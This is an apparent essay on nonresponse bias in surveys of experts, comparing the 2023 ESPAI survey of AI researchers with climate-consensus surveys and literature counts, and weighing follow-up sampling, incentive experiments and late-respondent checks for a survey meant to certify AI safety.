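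This is a sensible starting point, but the demographic differences don't limit how large the effect of opinion could be. In the weighting example above, researchers outside industry were about 1.8 times as likely to answer as those in industry, even though working in industry has no obvious connection with wanting to answer questions about the future of AI. An opinion about the survey's subject could matter as much. The piranha argument would also be weaker if the invitation had named the risks, because the opinion would then be directly relevant to the request.

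Grace also noted that the invitation was vague, and asked where the commenter had got the idea that researchers were unconcerned and why that source would be less biased than the survey. The commenter cited conversations with two computer science professors, one of whom had said that the results didn't match the views of friends and colleagues. Those friends and colleagues were not a random sample either. Christiano's impression of academic opinion was broadly consistent with the survey.

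The commenter proposed inviting only about 4,000 people and paying them $100 each. If 30 percent answered, the payments would total $120,000, less than the $138,000 she estimated for the 2023 survey. Christiano agreed that a smaller, better-paid survey could be a good way to measure nonresponse bias. Grace replied that her team had already tried $100 and that "if anything it lowered the response rate". The commenter found that hard to believe and asked whether the drop was statistically significant. Grace didn't answer in the thread. More recently, AI Impacts has suggested paying some respondents much more than $50 to estimate the bias.

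Another commenter asked for weighting but expected it to make little difference. The critic didn't say how large the bias was, and her opponents had no data on nonrespondents' opinions, so the thread ended without settling the question. She was right that the survey can't rule out substantial bias, though Christiano was also right that a low response rate doesn't make the answers worthless.

### Which way, and by how much?

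In ESPAI 2023, worried researchers probably answered somewhat more often than dismissive ones. The safety community's enthusiasm and the few known refusals both suggest this, and the shortage of researchers from Asia offsets only a little of the effect. The ratio of worried to dismissive researchers' response rates was most likely between 1 and 1.5, which would put the true share of worried researchers between 29 and 38 percent. A ratio of 2 is possible but harder to reconcile with a vague invitation, a generous payment and so many skeptical answers. A ratio slightly below 1 is also possible. This evidence supports modest confidence in the direction of the effect and low confidence in its size.

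AI Impacts could improve on these guesses by starting, as the charity experiment did, with people whose views are already known. Some of the researchers on ESPAI's list presumably signed one of the two widely publicized letters about AI safety that came out in 2023, before the survey. The organizers know who responded, so they could compare the response rate among signatories with the rate among everyone else. With 200 signatories on the list, the margin of error for their response rate would be about 5 percentage points, small enough to distinguish a typical rate of 15 percent from one 1.5 times as high. They could do the same for researchers who had publicly dismissed the risk, although someone would first have to compile a list.

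A good estimate for ESPAI might not apply to a certifying survey, because respondents would know the survey's purpose. If doubters were still 1.5 times as likely to answer as confident researchers, a reported agreement of 90 percent would mean a true figure of 93 percent. If confident researchers were 1.5 times as likely to answer instead, the true figure would be 86 percent, as calculated earlier.

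## How did climate science show consensus when most scientists did not answer?

Climate science offers the closest precedent for a certifying survey. Since 1996, several teams have asked scientists whether humans are causing global warming, and people have cited the results to argue that few experts doubt it, the same kind of claim a certifying survey would have to support. In the main climate surveys, 6 to 37 percent of the invited scientists responded, yet the conclusion has held up well.

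### The main surveys

Peter Doran and Maggie Kendall Zimmerman published the best-known survey in 2009. They took names from a directory of geoscience departments that also listed researchers at state geological surveys and federal facilities. They designed the survey to take less than two minutes. *Consensus revisited* (Myers, Doran and colleagues, 2021) repeated the survey ten years later with a verified email list of geoscience faculty.

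In *Scientists’ Views about Attribution of Global Warming*, Verheggen, Strengers and colleagues surveyed people who had published on climate change, its effects or ways to limit it. The team counted people as agreeing only if they considered greenhouse gases the largest cause of the warming, or tied for largest. This was a stricter test than Doran and Zimmerman's, which asked whether human activity was a "significant contributing factor" in changing temperatures.

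The sociologist Dennis Bray and the climate scientist Hans von Storch have run five surveys of climate scientists since 1996. In *The Bray and von Storch 5th International Survey of Climate Scientists 2015/2016* (2016), they say they used a convenience sample drawn from journal authors, institute staff and existing mailing lists.

| Survey | People invited | Answers | Response rate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
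| Doran and Zimmerman, 2009 | 10,257 | 3,146 | 31% | 82% agreed |
| Verheggen and colleagues, 2012 | about 6,550 | 1,868 | 29% | about 85% agreed |
| Bray and von Storch, 2013 | 4,491 | 286 | 6% | ratings from 1 to 7 |
| Bray and von Storch, 2015–16 | 3,879 | 651 | 17% | ratings from 1 to 7 |
| Myers and colleagues, 2019 | 10,929 | 2,780 | 25% | 91–100% agreed, depending on the group |

NCSE's *Polling scientists on climate change* reports on a smaller survey, in which J. Stuart Carlton's team picked 2,000 scientists at random from 12 American universities. Of the 1,868 they reached, 698 (37 percent) answered. The team also found general agreement that humans contribute to climate change.

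Bray and von Storch had the most trouble with their sample. The NASA climate scientist Gavin Schmidt wrote in *A new survey of scientists* (2008) that they had once lost control of who answered, after someone sent the survey's web address and password to a mailing list of climate skeptics. In later rounds the software kept only one questionnaire per invitation. Bray wrote in a discussion on the blog Klimazwiebel (2009) that critics had said the 2003 sample leaned toward skeptics and the 2008 sample leaned away from them.

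Bray and von Storch (2014), in *A survey of the perceptions of climate scientists 2013*, defended their low response rate as typical of online surveys of specialists, although rates in their own list of comparable surveys ranged from 2 to 58 percent. They cited the same analysis of 199 surveys that AI Impacts uses, but gave its pooled response rate of 13 percent, which is half the median. They also argued that scientists who chose not to take part should not criticize the results. That may be a fair answer to those scientists, but nonresponse still misleads the people who rely on the survey, most of whom never had the chance to answer it.

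### Agreement rose with specialism

Doran and Zimmerman's respondents came from all over the Earth sciences, and only about 5 percent were climate scientists. Their answers to the question about human activity differed a great deal by field:

| Group | Agreed |
|---|---|
| Economic geologists, who study mineral and fuel deposits | 48 of 103 (47%) |
| Meteorologists | 23 of 36 (64%) |
| All respondents | 82% |
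| Climate scientists with over half their recent papers on climate change | 75 of 77 (97%) |

The last row is one source of the claim that 97 percent of climate scientists agree. Critics have often pointed out that this number rests on the answers of 77 specialists, out of more than 10,000 people invited. A sample that small can still be informative. If the 77 were a random sample of such specialists, the usual 95 percent interval would run from about 91 to almost 100 percent.

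The larger problem is that nobody knows how many of the people invited were specialists, so the specialists' response rate is unknown. If they answered as often as everyone else, about 250 were invited and more than 170 of them did not answer.

Myers and colleagues later addressed part of this criticism. Their expert group was twice as large, and they checked its members' publications instead of relying on self-reports. Of 153 confirmed experts, 98.7 percent said the Earth is warming mostly because of human activity. All the experts with at least 20 recent climate papers agreed. Among meteorologists, agreement rose from 64 percent in the first survey to 91 percent in the second.

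Meteorologists, who work in a neighboring field, later moved toward the specialists' opinion. That shift matters because it would not be explained by people who already believed in human-caused warming choosing to specialize in it. Such self-selection could explain the 2009 pattern, and if it did, the specialists' agreement would be only weak evidence that they were right.

Checking publications was also worthwhile because people can exaggerate their expertise. In *FAQ for the article “Scientists’ Views about Attribution of Global Warming”* (2014), Verheggen reports that respondents known to reject the mainstream position claimed more fields of expertise than respondents as a whole, and more publications than their Google Scholar records suggested.

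### Did doubters answer less often?

Verheggen's survey gives a direct clue about who responds. The invitation list came mainly from a keyword search for climate papers and a database of climate scientists, according to PBL (2015), the Dutch environmental assessment agency that ran the survey. The database included about 200 people who had signed public statements against mainstream climate science. The team invited them so that the main criticisms would be represented, and they made up almost 5 percent of respondents.

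These people had declared their opinions before anyone invited them. They made up almost 5 percent of the 1,868 respondents, or about 90 people. Roughly 45 percent of the declared critics therefore answered, compared with 28 percent of everyone else, making the critics about 1.6 times as likely to answer. If all doubters were that much more likely to answer, the true level of agreement would have been 90 percent instead of 85.

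Both inputs are rounded. People who sign public statements are also probably more eager to be heard than doubters who stay quiet, so the ratio for doubters in general could have been lower, perhaps even below 1. Still, the ratio is evidence about how opinion relates to participation, which ESPAI's comparison of gender, region and citations could not provide.

### Counting papers instead of people

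A literature count avoids the problem of unanswered invitations because it rates published papers instead of asking scientists to respond. *Quantifying the Consensus on Anthropogenic Global Warming in the Scientific Literature* (Cook, Nuccitelli and colleagues, 2013) covered 11,944 abstracts of papers published between 1991 and 2011. Two volunteers rated each abstract without seeing the authors' names or the journal. The scale ran from an explicit statement that humans cause most of the warming to an explicit statement that they cause less than half. It also had a category for implicit endorsement, for instance when a paper assumed that greenhouse gases cause warming.

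The volunteers found that 66.4 percent of abstracts took no position on whether humans are causing global warming, 32.6 percent endorsed the view that they are, 0.7 percent rejected it and 0.3 percent were uncertain. Among abstracts that took a position, 97.1 percent endorsed that view.

The choice of denominator matters here as much as it does for response rates. The same ratings show that a third of all papers endorse the consensus, that 97 percent of the papers taking a position endorse it, and that more than 99 percent of all papers do not reject it. Cook and colleagues justify leaving out the majority of papers, which take no position, by arguing that scientists write about what is still in dispute and seldom restate what everyone accepts.

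They tested this by emailing 8,547 authors and asking them to rate their own papers in full. The 14 percent who responded covered 2,142 papers:

| Position | Volunteers, from the abstract | Authors, from the whole paper |
|---|---|---|
| Endorses | 791 (36.9%) | 1,342 (62.7%) |
| None or undecided | 1,339 (62.5%) | 761 (35.5%) |
| Rejects | 12 (0.6%) | 39 (1.8%) |

More than half of the papers that had looked neutral endorsed the consensus, according to the people who wrote them. The number of papers rejecting it also tripled, but 97.2 percent of the papers that took a position still endorsed it.

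This is only a partial check, because 86 percent of the authors didn't respond. But the volunteers had already rated every abstract, so we know how they rated the nonrespondents' papers. Authors rated 20 percent of the papers whose abstracts endorsed human-caused warming and 15 percent of those whose abstracts rejected it. The ratio of about 1.3 could easily be chance, since authors rated only 12 papers in the second group. If the ratio is real, correcting for it lowers the 97.2 percent to about 96.

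Cook and colleagues' raters were volunteers for Skeptical Science, a website that rebuts arguments against mainstream climate science, and they accepted the consensus. Each abstract received two ratings of its position, which initially differed in a third of cases. Cook and colleagues acknowledge that the raters' opinions could have influenced the ratings, but scientists who rated their own papers judged them more favorable to the consensus than the volunteers did.

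In *Quantifying the consensus on anthropogenic global warming in the literature* (2014), the economist Richard Tol argued that the count used an unrepresentative sample and unreliable ratings, but he accepted that the literature overwhelmingly supports human causation. A further dispute in 2016 was largely about whose opinion should count. Tol used earlier surveys to argue for a lower level of agreement. *Consensus on consensus*, a reply by researchers behind several of the surveys and counts, objected that his figures came from non-experts such as economic geologists and from a self-selected group.

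The rules for classifying papers can also change the result. In 2004 the historian of science Naomi Oreskes reported that 75 percent of 928 abstracts accepted the consensus and none rejected it. Cook and colleagues rated nearly the same set and found that only 28 percent endorsed it. Oreskes had assumed that papers about the effects of warming, or about cutting emissions, accepted its human cause. Cook and colleagues also found no rejections in that set, so the two studies differed only in how they classified abstracts that did not state a position.

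### Counting signatures

*Expert Credibility in Climate Change* (Anderegg, Prall and colleagues, 2010) used public records instead of a questionnaire. It classified 1,372 researchers as convinced by the evidence for human-caused warming if they had signed statements supporting action or helped write the scientific volume of the IPCC's 2007 report, and as unconvinced if they had signed statements expressing skepticism. It then compared how much each group had published and how often others cited that group's work. Of the 200 researchers who had published most on climate, about 97 percent were convinced.

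Critics objected that this left out everyone who had never declared an opinion. Anderegg and colleagues agreed, but noted that some employers forbid staff to sign such statements and that "the undeclared are not necessarily undecided". They cited Doran and Zimmerman's survey, among others, to show that researchers gave similar answers when asked directly.

Another objection was that contributing to an IPCC report doesn't prove that someone accepts its conclusion. Only 117 of the 619 contributors had signed a statement on the convinced side, and one had signed a statement on the unconvinced side. Anderegg and colleagues repeated the analysis without relying on IPCC authorship and got similar results.

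Some critics argued that journals suppress skeptical research, which would make the unconvinced look less expert than they are. Anderegg and colleagues replied that nobody had produced data to support this, and that Google Scholar, their source, indexes journals that welcome such papers. They also compared PhDs, which don't depend on publishing in journals. In a sample of the unconvinced, 30 percent had no documented PhD or had one outside the natural sciences, compared with an estimated 5 percent of mainstream climate researchers.

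### Why low response did not overturn the conclusion

Surveys and literature counts are vulnerable to different errors. A survey could overstate agreement if doubters ignored it, and a literature count could do so if the people rating abstracts were biased. All of these methods would exaggerate agreement by a similar amount only if several unrelated errors happened to have similar effects.

However, the methods were not fully independent. Cook also worked on Verheggen's survey and on *Consensus revisited*. Prall, one of Anderegg's co-authors, compiled the database that Verheggen's team used for its invitations. That team also searched for papers using the same phrases and dates as Cook and colleagues, and Bray and von Storch's mailing list included authors from Oreskes's study. The teams therefore studied overlapping groups of people and might have made the same mistakes about who counts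 as an expert. Their agreement is better evidence against nonresponse bias than against coverage error.

IPCC assessment reports are another comparison, because IPCC authors review the evidence in writing instead of voting on it. Harper (2021) describes how their conclusions have become firmer. In 1996 the IPCC wrote that "the balance of evidence suggests" a human influence, and by 2014 it considered human influence "extremely likely" to be the dominant cause of recent warming. In 2021 it called human influence on warming "unequivocal" (Monash Lens, 2021). These reports are based on temperature records and the physics of the greenhouse effect, which scientists understood long before anyone surveyed them about it.

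The surveys also found such strong agreement that ordinary nonresponse bias could hardly have reversed it. If only 50 or 80 percent of the people asked really agreed, those who agreed would have to have been more likely to answer than those who didn't, and the table shows by what factor. It counts everyone who didn't agree as a doubter.

| Reported agreement | Ratio needed for a true 50% | Ratio needed for a true 80% |
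|---|---|---|
| 82%, all of Doran and Zimmerman's respondents | 4.6 | 1.1 |
| 85%, all of Verheggen and colleagues' respondents | 5.7 | 1.4 |
| 90%, those with more than 10 climate papers | 9 | 2.3 |
| 75 of 77, Doran and Zimmerman's specialists | 38 | 9.4 |
| 151 of 153, Myers and colleagues' experts | 76 | 19 |

The two response-rate ratios we can estimate from climate data are far smaller: about 1.3 in favor of papers that endorse the consensus, and about 1.6 in favor of its declared critics. The figures for specialists are less certain than they look, because each depends on only two people who disagreed. But even if true agreement in Doran and Zimmerman's specialist group was 91 percent, the bottom of its margin of error, concealing an even split would require a ratio of 10.

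Nonresponse could still have changed the exact figures, so the surveys of the wider field can't show with much confidence whether agreement was 85 percent or 80. That hardly mattered in the climate debate, because the public dispute was about whether most experts agreed.

### Does the argument carry over to AI safety?

Climate surveys mostly asked about the cause of warming that scientists had already measured, whereas a survey to certify AI safety would ask about a system that nobody has built. Climate scientists are also less united on other questions. In Klimazwiebel (2014), Bray noted that they had fairly low confidence in how well climate models handle clouds but considerably more in how well the same models simulate temperatures, so the question about clouds alone would have given a very different impression of the field.

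Questions about the future also depend on what people will do. The IPCC does not assign probabilities to its emission scenarios. *Perceptions of carbon dioxide emission reductions and future warming among climate experts* reports a survey of 211 IPCC authors, most of whom doubted that the world would meet the Paris target of keeping warming well below 2 °C. Their doubt was about governments and industry as well as physics. The Statement on Superintelligence requires a similar judgment because it includes the condition that development "will be done" safely.

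A literature count would be much harder for AI safety. A paper about cutting emissions usually assumes that emissions cause warming, so a rater can reasonably count it as implicit endorsement. A paper proposing a new alignment method assumes only that alignment needs work, and its author might think the problem is nearly solved or expect every known method to fail. Most machine learning papers are about something else, and few are likely to take a position on whether superintelligence can be built safely. Cook and colleagues could interpret silence as acceptance because authors' ratings supported that interpretation, but AI papers may be silent only because the subject never came up.

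Signatures can also go out of date. One researcher complained that Anderegg and colleagues had classified him by a statement he signed in 1992. Opinions about AI safety could change much faster. Someone who signed a warning about superintelligence in 2025 might change their mind after seeing a convincing safety method in 2030, or might sign a stronger warning.

Smaller differences in response rates could also change the result for AI, because researchers disagree widely. In ESPAI's 2023 survey, 38 percent of respondents were worried, but the field could have been evenly split if the others were only 1.6 times as likely to answer. Opinion may have shifted by the time anyone runs a certifying survey, but even 90 percent agreement among respondents might not show that a field had met a government's 80 percent threshold. As the table shows, true agreement could fall short of 80 percent if researchers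 who agreed were 2.3 times as likely to answer as those who didn't. They would have to be 9 times as likely to answer for the field to be evenly split.

Higher agreement among more specialized researchers would strengthen an AI survey, as it did the climate surveys, especially if the people who had spent years trying to break safety methods were the most confident that the methods worked.

The climate consensus also formed over decades, which gave skeptics time to challenge it. According to Cook and colleagues, Bray and von Storch's repeated surveys show agreement increasing from 1996 onward. New measurements and IPCC reports accumulated over the same period. A certifying survey might have to judge a safety method that is a few months old, before other laboratories have had much chance to find out where it fails.

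## How can a survey reach the people who ignored it?

If a certifying survey finds weaker agreement than there is among climate specialists, the surveyor will need to know what the researchers who didn't respond think. Statisticians have had a method for this since the 1940s. The surveyor picks a small random sample of the people who didn't respond, makes a much greater effort to reach them, and stops contacting the rest.

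### The follow-up sample

In *The Problem of Nonresponse in Sample Surveys* (1946, republished in 2004), the American statisticians Hansen and Hurwitz proposed sending cheap mail questionnaires and then interviewing a random subset of the people who hadn't replied. This subset is the *follow-up sample*.

Suppose a surveyor invites 1,000 researchers, picked at random from a list, and 200 answer. Of these, 180 say superintelligence can be built safely. The surveyor then draws 200 names at random from the 800 who did not answer. Over the next few weeks, staff telephone these 200 people, send them letters, offer them more money and shorten the questionnaire to its main question. Of the 200, 140 answer.

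| | People pursued | Answered | Said yes | Share who said yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First wave | 1,000 | 200 | 180 | 90% |
| Follow-up sample | 200 | 140 | 84 | 60% |

Adding up all the answers would give 264 yes out of 340, or 78 percent. That is too high, because the 200 people who answered at first represent only themselves, while the follow-up sample represents all 800 who didn't. The surveyor has to weight each result by that group's share of everyone invited:

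0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 60% = 66%

So the estimate falls from 90 percent to 66 percent. This new estimate assumes that the 60 people in the follow-up sample who still haven't answered would have answered like the other 140. *Subsampling for Non-Response Follow-Up in Social Surveys* (Mather, Boulet and Brennan, 2024) points out that Hansen and Hurwitz avoided this problem by assuming that everyone in the follow-up sample would answer. In practice some people never do, but the surveyor can calculate worst-case bounds for them. Agreement in the follow-up sample would be 42 percent (84 out of 200) if all 60 had said no, and 72 percent (144 out of 200) if all 60 had said yes.

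lowest = 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 42% = 51.6%

highest = 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 72% = 75.6%

The true share is therefore between about 52 and 76 percent, whereas after the first wave it could have been anywhere from 18 to 98 percent. Sampling error could widen the new range by 5 or 6 points at each end, but 90 percent would still be well outside it.

This method increases the margin of error because each answer in the follow-up sample counts for nearly six people (800 divided by 140), so a few unusual respondents can change the result. The margin of error for the 66 percent estimate is between 6 and 7 points, about the same as for a random sample of 200, even though 340 people answered.

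The surveyor must choose the follow-up sample at random and then concentrate on those people, even those who seem unlikely to respond. Pursuing whoever seems easiest to persuade would bring in more answers, but from people who again selected themselves. *Strategies for subsampling nonrespondents for economic programs* makes a similar argument about business surveys. When small businesses in effect opt in, statisticians can question whether the respondents are still a random sample. A random follow-up sample may limit that problem.

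### Surveys that already do this

The General Social Survey (GSS), a long-running survey of American households, adopted this design in 2004. *The Subsampling of Nonrespondents on the 2004 General Social Survey* (Smith 2006) describes how it worked. After about ten weeks, interviewers had completed 2,162 interviews, and 2,171 people had not taken part but might still be persuaded. The team kept a random half of the second group, 1,086 people, and dropped the rest. Interviewers then spent about ten more weeks on those who remained, along with 143 people who had made appointments or given partial interviews. They finished with 2,812 interviews and a response rate of 70.4 percent.

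That rate is weighted. Because the team pursued half of the nonrespondents, each interview from that half counts twice. Smith's planning example has 5,000 eligible households, of which 2,500 answer at first and 500 answer out of a follow-up sample of 1,250:

(2,500 + 2 × 500) / 5,000 = 70%

The people interviewed in the second phase were more likely than the first group to have a degree, a high income and a full-time job, and to be Democrats. The two groups did not differ significantly in gender, race or marital status. A surveyor who compared only those three traits would have missed the difference in politics.

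Smith also describes the National Survey of Family Growth, which changed its methods for the second phase on the theory that the original ones had already failed with the people who hadn't responded. It used its most productive interviewers and adjusted the payments. The response rate was 64 percent in the first phase and 40 percent in the follow-up sample, for a combined rate of 78 or 79 percent. The first phase had attracted more teenagers, and the second brought in older people.

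Statistics Canada tried a gentler version in which nobody was dropped completely. Mather and colleagues report that interviewers for its Canadian Social Survey telephoned a random 75 percent of nonrespondents in fall 2022 and a random half in early 2024, while the rest continued to get letters, emails and text messages. In simulations based on the survey, making fewer calls did not noticeably increase bias as long as the weights accounted for the design. But if people failed to answer for an unrecorded reason, such as being busy, some bias remained even when interviewers telephoned everyone. Following up with only a sample saves money, but it can't reach people who would still not have answered if everyone had been followed up in the same way.

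Interviewers for these surveys could visit or telephone people, but someone surveying AI researchers may start with only an email address.

### What makes busy professionals answer?

Most of the relevant trials involve doctors, who resemble AI researchers in being busy, well paid and tired of questionnaires. Promising them money by email persuades few more of them to respond. Hawa, Bane and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of Incentives on Physician Participation in Research Surveys*, emailed more than 20,000 people on a list of American neurologists and randomly offered them between nothing and $75. After four reminders, 1.1 percent of those offered nothing had completed the survey, compared with 2.9 percent of those offered $75.

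Incentives had even less effect in a trial with a population closer to ESPAI's. *Altruistic donation to improve survey responses* describes a survey emailed to 2,227 people in 111 countries, most of whom had recently published research. Of those offered nothing, 13.3 percent answered, compared with 14.4 percent of those offered a gift card and 11.1 percent of those offered a donation to charity. Chance could explain these differences. The donation result is relevant to ESPAI because in some countries it could offer only donations. *The effectiveness of recruitment strategies on general practitioner’s survey response rates*, a review of surveys of family doctors, covers a British trial in which an offer of £10 in cash roughly tripled the odds of an answer, while a £10 donation had no clear effect.

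Paying people before they answer gets more responses than promising to pay them afterward. In *Risks and rewards of using prepaid vs. postpaid incentive checks*, Wiant, Geisen and colleagues (2018) mailed a questionnaire to 3,465 American cancer doctors. Most got a $50 check in the first envelope, and the rest were promised $50 on completion. Forty-one percent of those paid in advance answered, compared with 29 percent of the others. Only 6 percent of nonrespondents cashed the check. The team estimated that paying in advance would cost 30 percent less for the same number of answers, because people replied sooner and needed fewer reminders. In *Differential effects of pre and post-payment on neurologists' response rates*, Kanaan, Wessely and Armstrong (2010) found a similar result with all the practicing consultant neurologists in Britain. Enclosing a book token with the questionnaire doubled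 the odds of an answer, while promising one had no discernible effect.

A change of contact method can help too. Marcus, Olfson and colleagues (2026), in *A Randomized Experiment of Mailed Incentives to Improve Emergency Physician Survey Participation*, tested it on people who had already ignored a survey. They sent 280 emergency doctors an email and five reminders over about five months, promising $200 for an 11-minute questionnaire. Only 20 doctors (7 percent) completed it. The team then sent hand-signed letters, in envelopes with a commemorative stamp, to 200 of those who hadn't:

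| What the envelope contained | Completed the survey |
|---|---|
| Letter only | 8.8% |
| Letter and a debit card, to be loaded with the $200 on completion | 23.3% |
| Letter and a $2 bill | 35.6% |
| Letter, card and $2 bill | 29.1% |

All four groups could still earn the $200. With around 50 doctors in each group, the differences between the last three rows could easily be due to chance, but the $2 bill clearly drew more responses than the letter alone. This would be harder with AI researchers. Marcus and colleagues had to leave out 60 doctors for whom they had no verified home address, and a $2 bill may mean less to a researcher in Beijing than to a doctor in Ohio.

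There is less evidence about endorsements and shorter questionnaires. Wiant and colleagues enclosed an endorsement from the American Society of Clinical Oncology with every questionnaire, so their trial can't show whether it helped. Their 12-page booklet got a far higher response rate than the 11-minute online survey of emergency doctors, which suggests that length is not the main obstacle. Shortening the questionnaire would still do no harm in a certifying survey, where one question matters most.

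Staff could also look for members of the follow-up sample at a conference such as NeurIPS. They would have to seek them out by name, because a stand with a sign would attract volunteers. Researchers who attend are probably easier to reach than those who stay at home. Some might also hesitate to tell a stranger in person that their employer's technology is unsafe, though a sealed questionnaire or a private link would reduce this problem.

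Adding information to the invitation can raise response, but it may do so more in some groups than in others. In one experiment in *Invitation appeals and STEM academic scientists research participation*, public health faculty who were told more about surveys on health topics were about 15 percentage points more likely to answer than those told nothing, though the evidence was weak. Other groups showed no significant difference. An email that explains why a certifying survey matters could similarly appeal most to people who already care about AI safety.

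### Payments as a test for bias

Randomly varying the payment can also reveal something about the people who wouldn't otherwise have answered. Suppose a surveyor offers $50 to 1,000 randomly chosen researchers and $200 to another 1,000. In the $50 group, 150 people answer, and 135 of them say superintelligence can be built safely. In the $200 group, 250 people answer, and 200 of them say so.

Because the two groups were alike to begin with, about 150 people in the second group would have answered for $50, and about 135 of those would have said yes. The larger payment therefore won over 100 extra people, of whom 65 said yes. In general, if *f*<sub>1</sub> and *f*<sub>2</sub> are the response rates at the lower and higher payment, and *s*<sub>1</sub> and *s*<sub>2</sub> the shares who say yes:

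share among people won over = (*f*<sub>2</sub>*s*<sub>2</sub> − *f*<sub>1</sub>*s*<sub>1</sub>) / (*f*<sub>2</sub> − *f*<sub>1</sub>)

This assumes that everyone who would answer for $50 would also answer for $200. The 90 percent agreement in the $50 group would look doubtful, since only 65 percent of the next most willing people agree.

*Selection in Surveys* (Dutz, Huitfeldt and colleagues, 2021) reports such a test in Norway. In April 2020 the national statistics agency invited a random sample of 10,000 adults, mostly online, to take a survey about work during the first COVID-19 lockdown. It randomly assigned each person a chance, from 0 to 10 percent, of winning a prepaid card worth about $110. The researchers could check the result because the agency could look up everyone's earnings and employment in official records, including those of people who never answered.

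| | No payment | High chance of payment | Everyone invited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response rate | 45.7% | 51.6% | – |
| Had applied for unemployment benefits, according to the survey | 7.5% | 10.4% | – |
| Average monthly earnings before the lockdown, according to records | about $3,670 | about $4,030 | about $3,100 |

The second row tests for nonresponse bias. Without it, the two groups' answers should have differed only by chance, but they differed by more than that. About a third of the people who answered only because of the payment had applied for benefits. The third row shows that the higher payment raised the response rate by 6 percentage points but also increased the error in average earnings from 18 percent to 30 percent. Weighting by age, gender, immigration status and education left substantial bias and sometimes made it worse.

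Dutz and colleagues explain this by distinguishing people who saw the invitation but didn't find the payment worthwhile from people who never saw it. Money can persuade only the first group. In Norway, that group tended to earn more, while people who never saw the invitation probably earned less. Assuming that the remaining nonrespondents resembled the people persuaded by money would therefore have led to a large error. The widely used Heckman correction, which relies on roughly that assumption, put employment before the lockdown at 83 percent, when the true figure was 57 percent.

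Myers and Tham (2023), in *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, applied the same correction, Heckman's method, to the National Survey of Academic Researchers. The survey's organizers emailed 131,672 American professors, and 3.3 percent completed it, according to *Productivity Beliefs and Efficiency in Science* (2025). The correction relied on random variation in the reminders and offers professors received, including a gift-card lottery and a vote on which charities would get a donation. Myers and Tham found that respondents and nonrespondents differed by only about 5 percent on most of the measures they could check, such as research funding. That is reassuring about funding, but because 97 percent of professors did not complete the survey, the correction has to extrapolate much further than it did in Norway.

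ESPAI's payment pilot, in which offering $50 brought in substantially more answers than offering nothing, had the right structure for this test but was too small. Suppose 100 of the roughly 1,000 unpaid researchers answered in the first four days, as did 150 of those offered $50. If 38 percent of the unpaid respondents were worried, the share in the paid group would have to differ by about 12 points before chance became an unlikely explanation. That would require the share worried among the 50 extra people to be about 37 points higher or lower than among the rest. The pilot could have detected a huge bias, but it would probably have missed a moderate one. It also couldn't measure the views of people who ignored the $50 offer.

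AI Impacts has suggested paying some respondents much more, which could reach part of that remaining group. The team would have to choose at random who got the larger offer, and the offer would have to raise the response rate substantially. If $200 raised it by only a point or two, as the gift card did in the 111-country trial, the extra respondents would be too few to learn anything from. Grace recalls that $100 did no better than $50, so a larger offer might not help. A clear difference in opinion between the two groups would show that the survey was biased, but similar answers would be weaker evidence that it wasn't, because people who never read the email or who refuse on principle would be missing from both groups.

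In Norway, Dutz and colleagues found no sign that payments changed what people said, and 98 percent of the answers about unemployment benefits matched official records. Those were questions of fact, but there is no obvious reason a $200 payment would push a researcher toward yes rather than no, as long as it doesn't depend on the answer.

### Can late answers stand in for missing ones?

A cheaper check, which needs no extra payments or staff, is to compare people who answered at once with those who answered only after several reminders. The surveyor then assumes that people who never answered resemble the late group. J. Scott Armstrong and Terry Overton made this method popular with a 1977 paper on mail surveys. The assumption is plausible because late respondents would have been nonrespondents if the survey had closed earlier.

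Suppose that in the first wave of the invented survey, 110 of the first 120 people to answer said yes, as did 70 of the last 80. Agreement falls slightly, from 92 percent to 88 percent. Assuming the 800 people who didn't answer would have agreed at the same rate as the last 80, the overall estimate is 88 percent, compared with 66 percent from the follow-up sample.

The estimates can differ that much because people's reasons for answering late differ from their reasons for not answering at all. A reminder works on someone who missed the first email or was busy that week, but not on someone who distrusts the survey, and that person will never appear among the late respondents. In the Norwegian survey, people who answered after the main reminder earned less than earlier respondents, while people persuaded by money earned more. Nonrespondents did earn less, so the late group happened to be the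 better guide, but nobody could have known that without the official records.

Whether someone counts as late also depends on the survey. Among the doctors who answered in Wiant and colleagues' trial, 69 percent of the prepaid group did so before the second mailing, compared with 57 percent of the other group. Presumably, some of the same kinds of doctors answered early in one group and late in the other. Most researchers had only nine days to answer ESPAI in 2023, so early and late respondents could have answered just a few days apart.

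Opinions can also change while a survey is open. Earnings before a lockdown stay the same whenever someone reports them, but Dutz and colleagues note that assuming such stability is less attractive for attitudes. If a serious AI accident happened between the first wave and the follow-up, people who ignored the first wave could look more doubtful only because they answered later. The surveyor could guard against this by asking a few first-wave respondents the question again.

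A large difference between early and late answers is therefore a reason to distrust the survey's result, but a small difference doesn't justify relying on it.

### A large survey or a small one?

Intensive follow-up need not cost more than a mass mailing. If everyone who answered ESPAI in 2023 had taken the $50, the payments would have come to about $139,000. A surveyor could pay $200 each to 700 people out of a random sample of 1,000 for almost the same amount, $140,000. The table compares the two approaches for a survey in which 90 percent of respondents say superintelligence can be built safely.

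| People invited | Response rate | Payments | Margin of error from chance | Worst-case bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18,459 at $50 | 15% | $139,000 | 1.1 points | 13.5–98.5% |
| 1,000 at $200 | 70% | $140,000 | 2.2 points | 63–93% |
| 1,000 at $200 | 30% | $60,000 | 3.4 points | 27–97% |

The smaller survey has a slightly larger margin of error but much narrower bounds. With a 70 percent response rate, confident researchers could be at most about five times as likely to answer as doubters, instead of 58 times. A small sample also makes advance payment and personal letters affordable. Hawa and colleagues rejected paying in advance because their mailing list was so long.

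However, nobody has shown that $200 would bring a 70 percent response from AI researchers. The same promise, sent by email, drew responses from only 7 percent of emergency doctors. If a letter with a $2 bill then persuaded 36 percent of the rest, the total would be about 40 percent. Higher rates are possible in some professions. Fifty-nine percent of British neurologists answered Kanaan and colleagues' postal survey, and Hawa and colleagues cite an earlier trial in which 68 percent of doctors answered for a $50 check. But AI researchers are spread around the world, and some employees of frontier companies earn $200 in less than an hour.

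The experiment would be cheap, because the surveyor would pay the promised money only to people who answer. In the last row of the table, the surveyor would have $80,000 left for telephone calls, letters and visits to conferences. But the three rows leave out staff time, which would probably be a much larger share of the cost in the small survey than in the large one.

A follow-up sample could give a more precise estimate for the same money. In the worked example, paying $50 to each of the 200 people who answered at first and $200 to each of the 140 who answered later would cost $38,000. With $140,000, the surveyor could make every group about 3.7 times as large, which would reduce the margin of error from between 6 and 7 points to about 3.4. The worst-case bounds would still be 24 points apart, because the same share of people would not respond.

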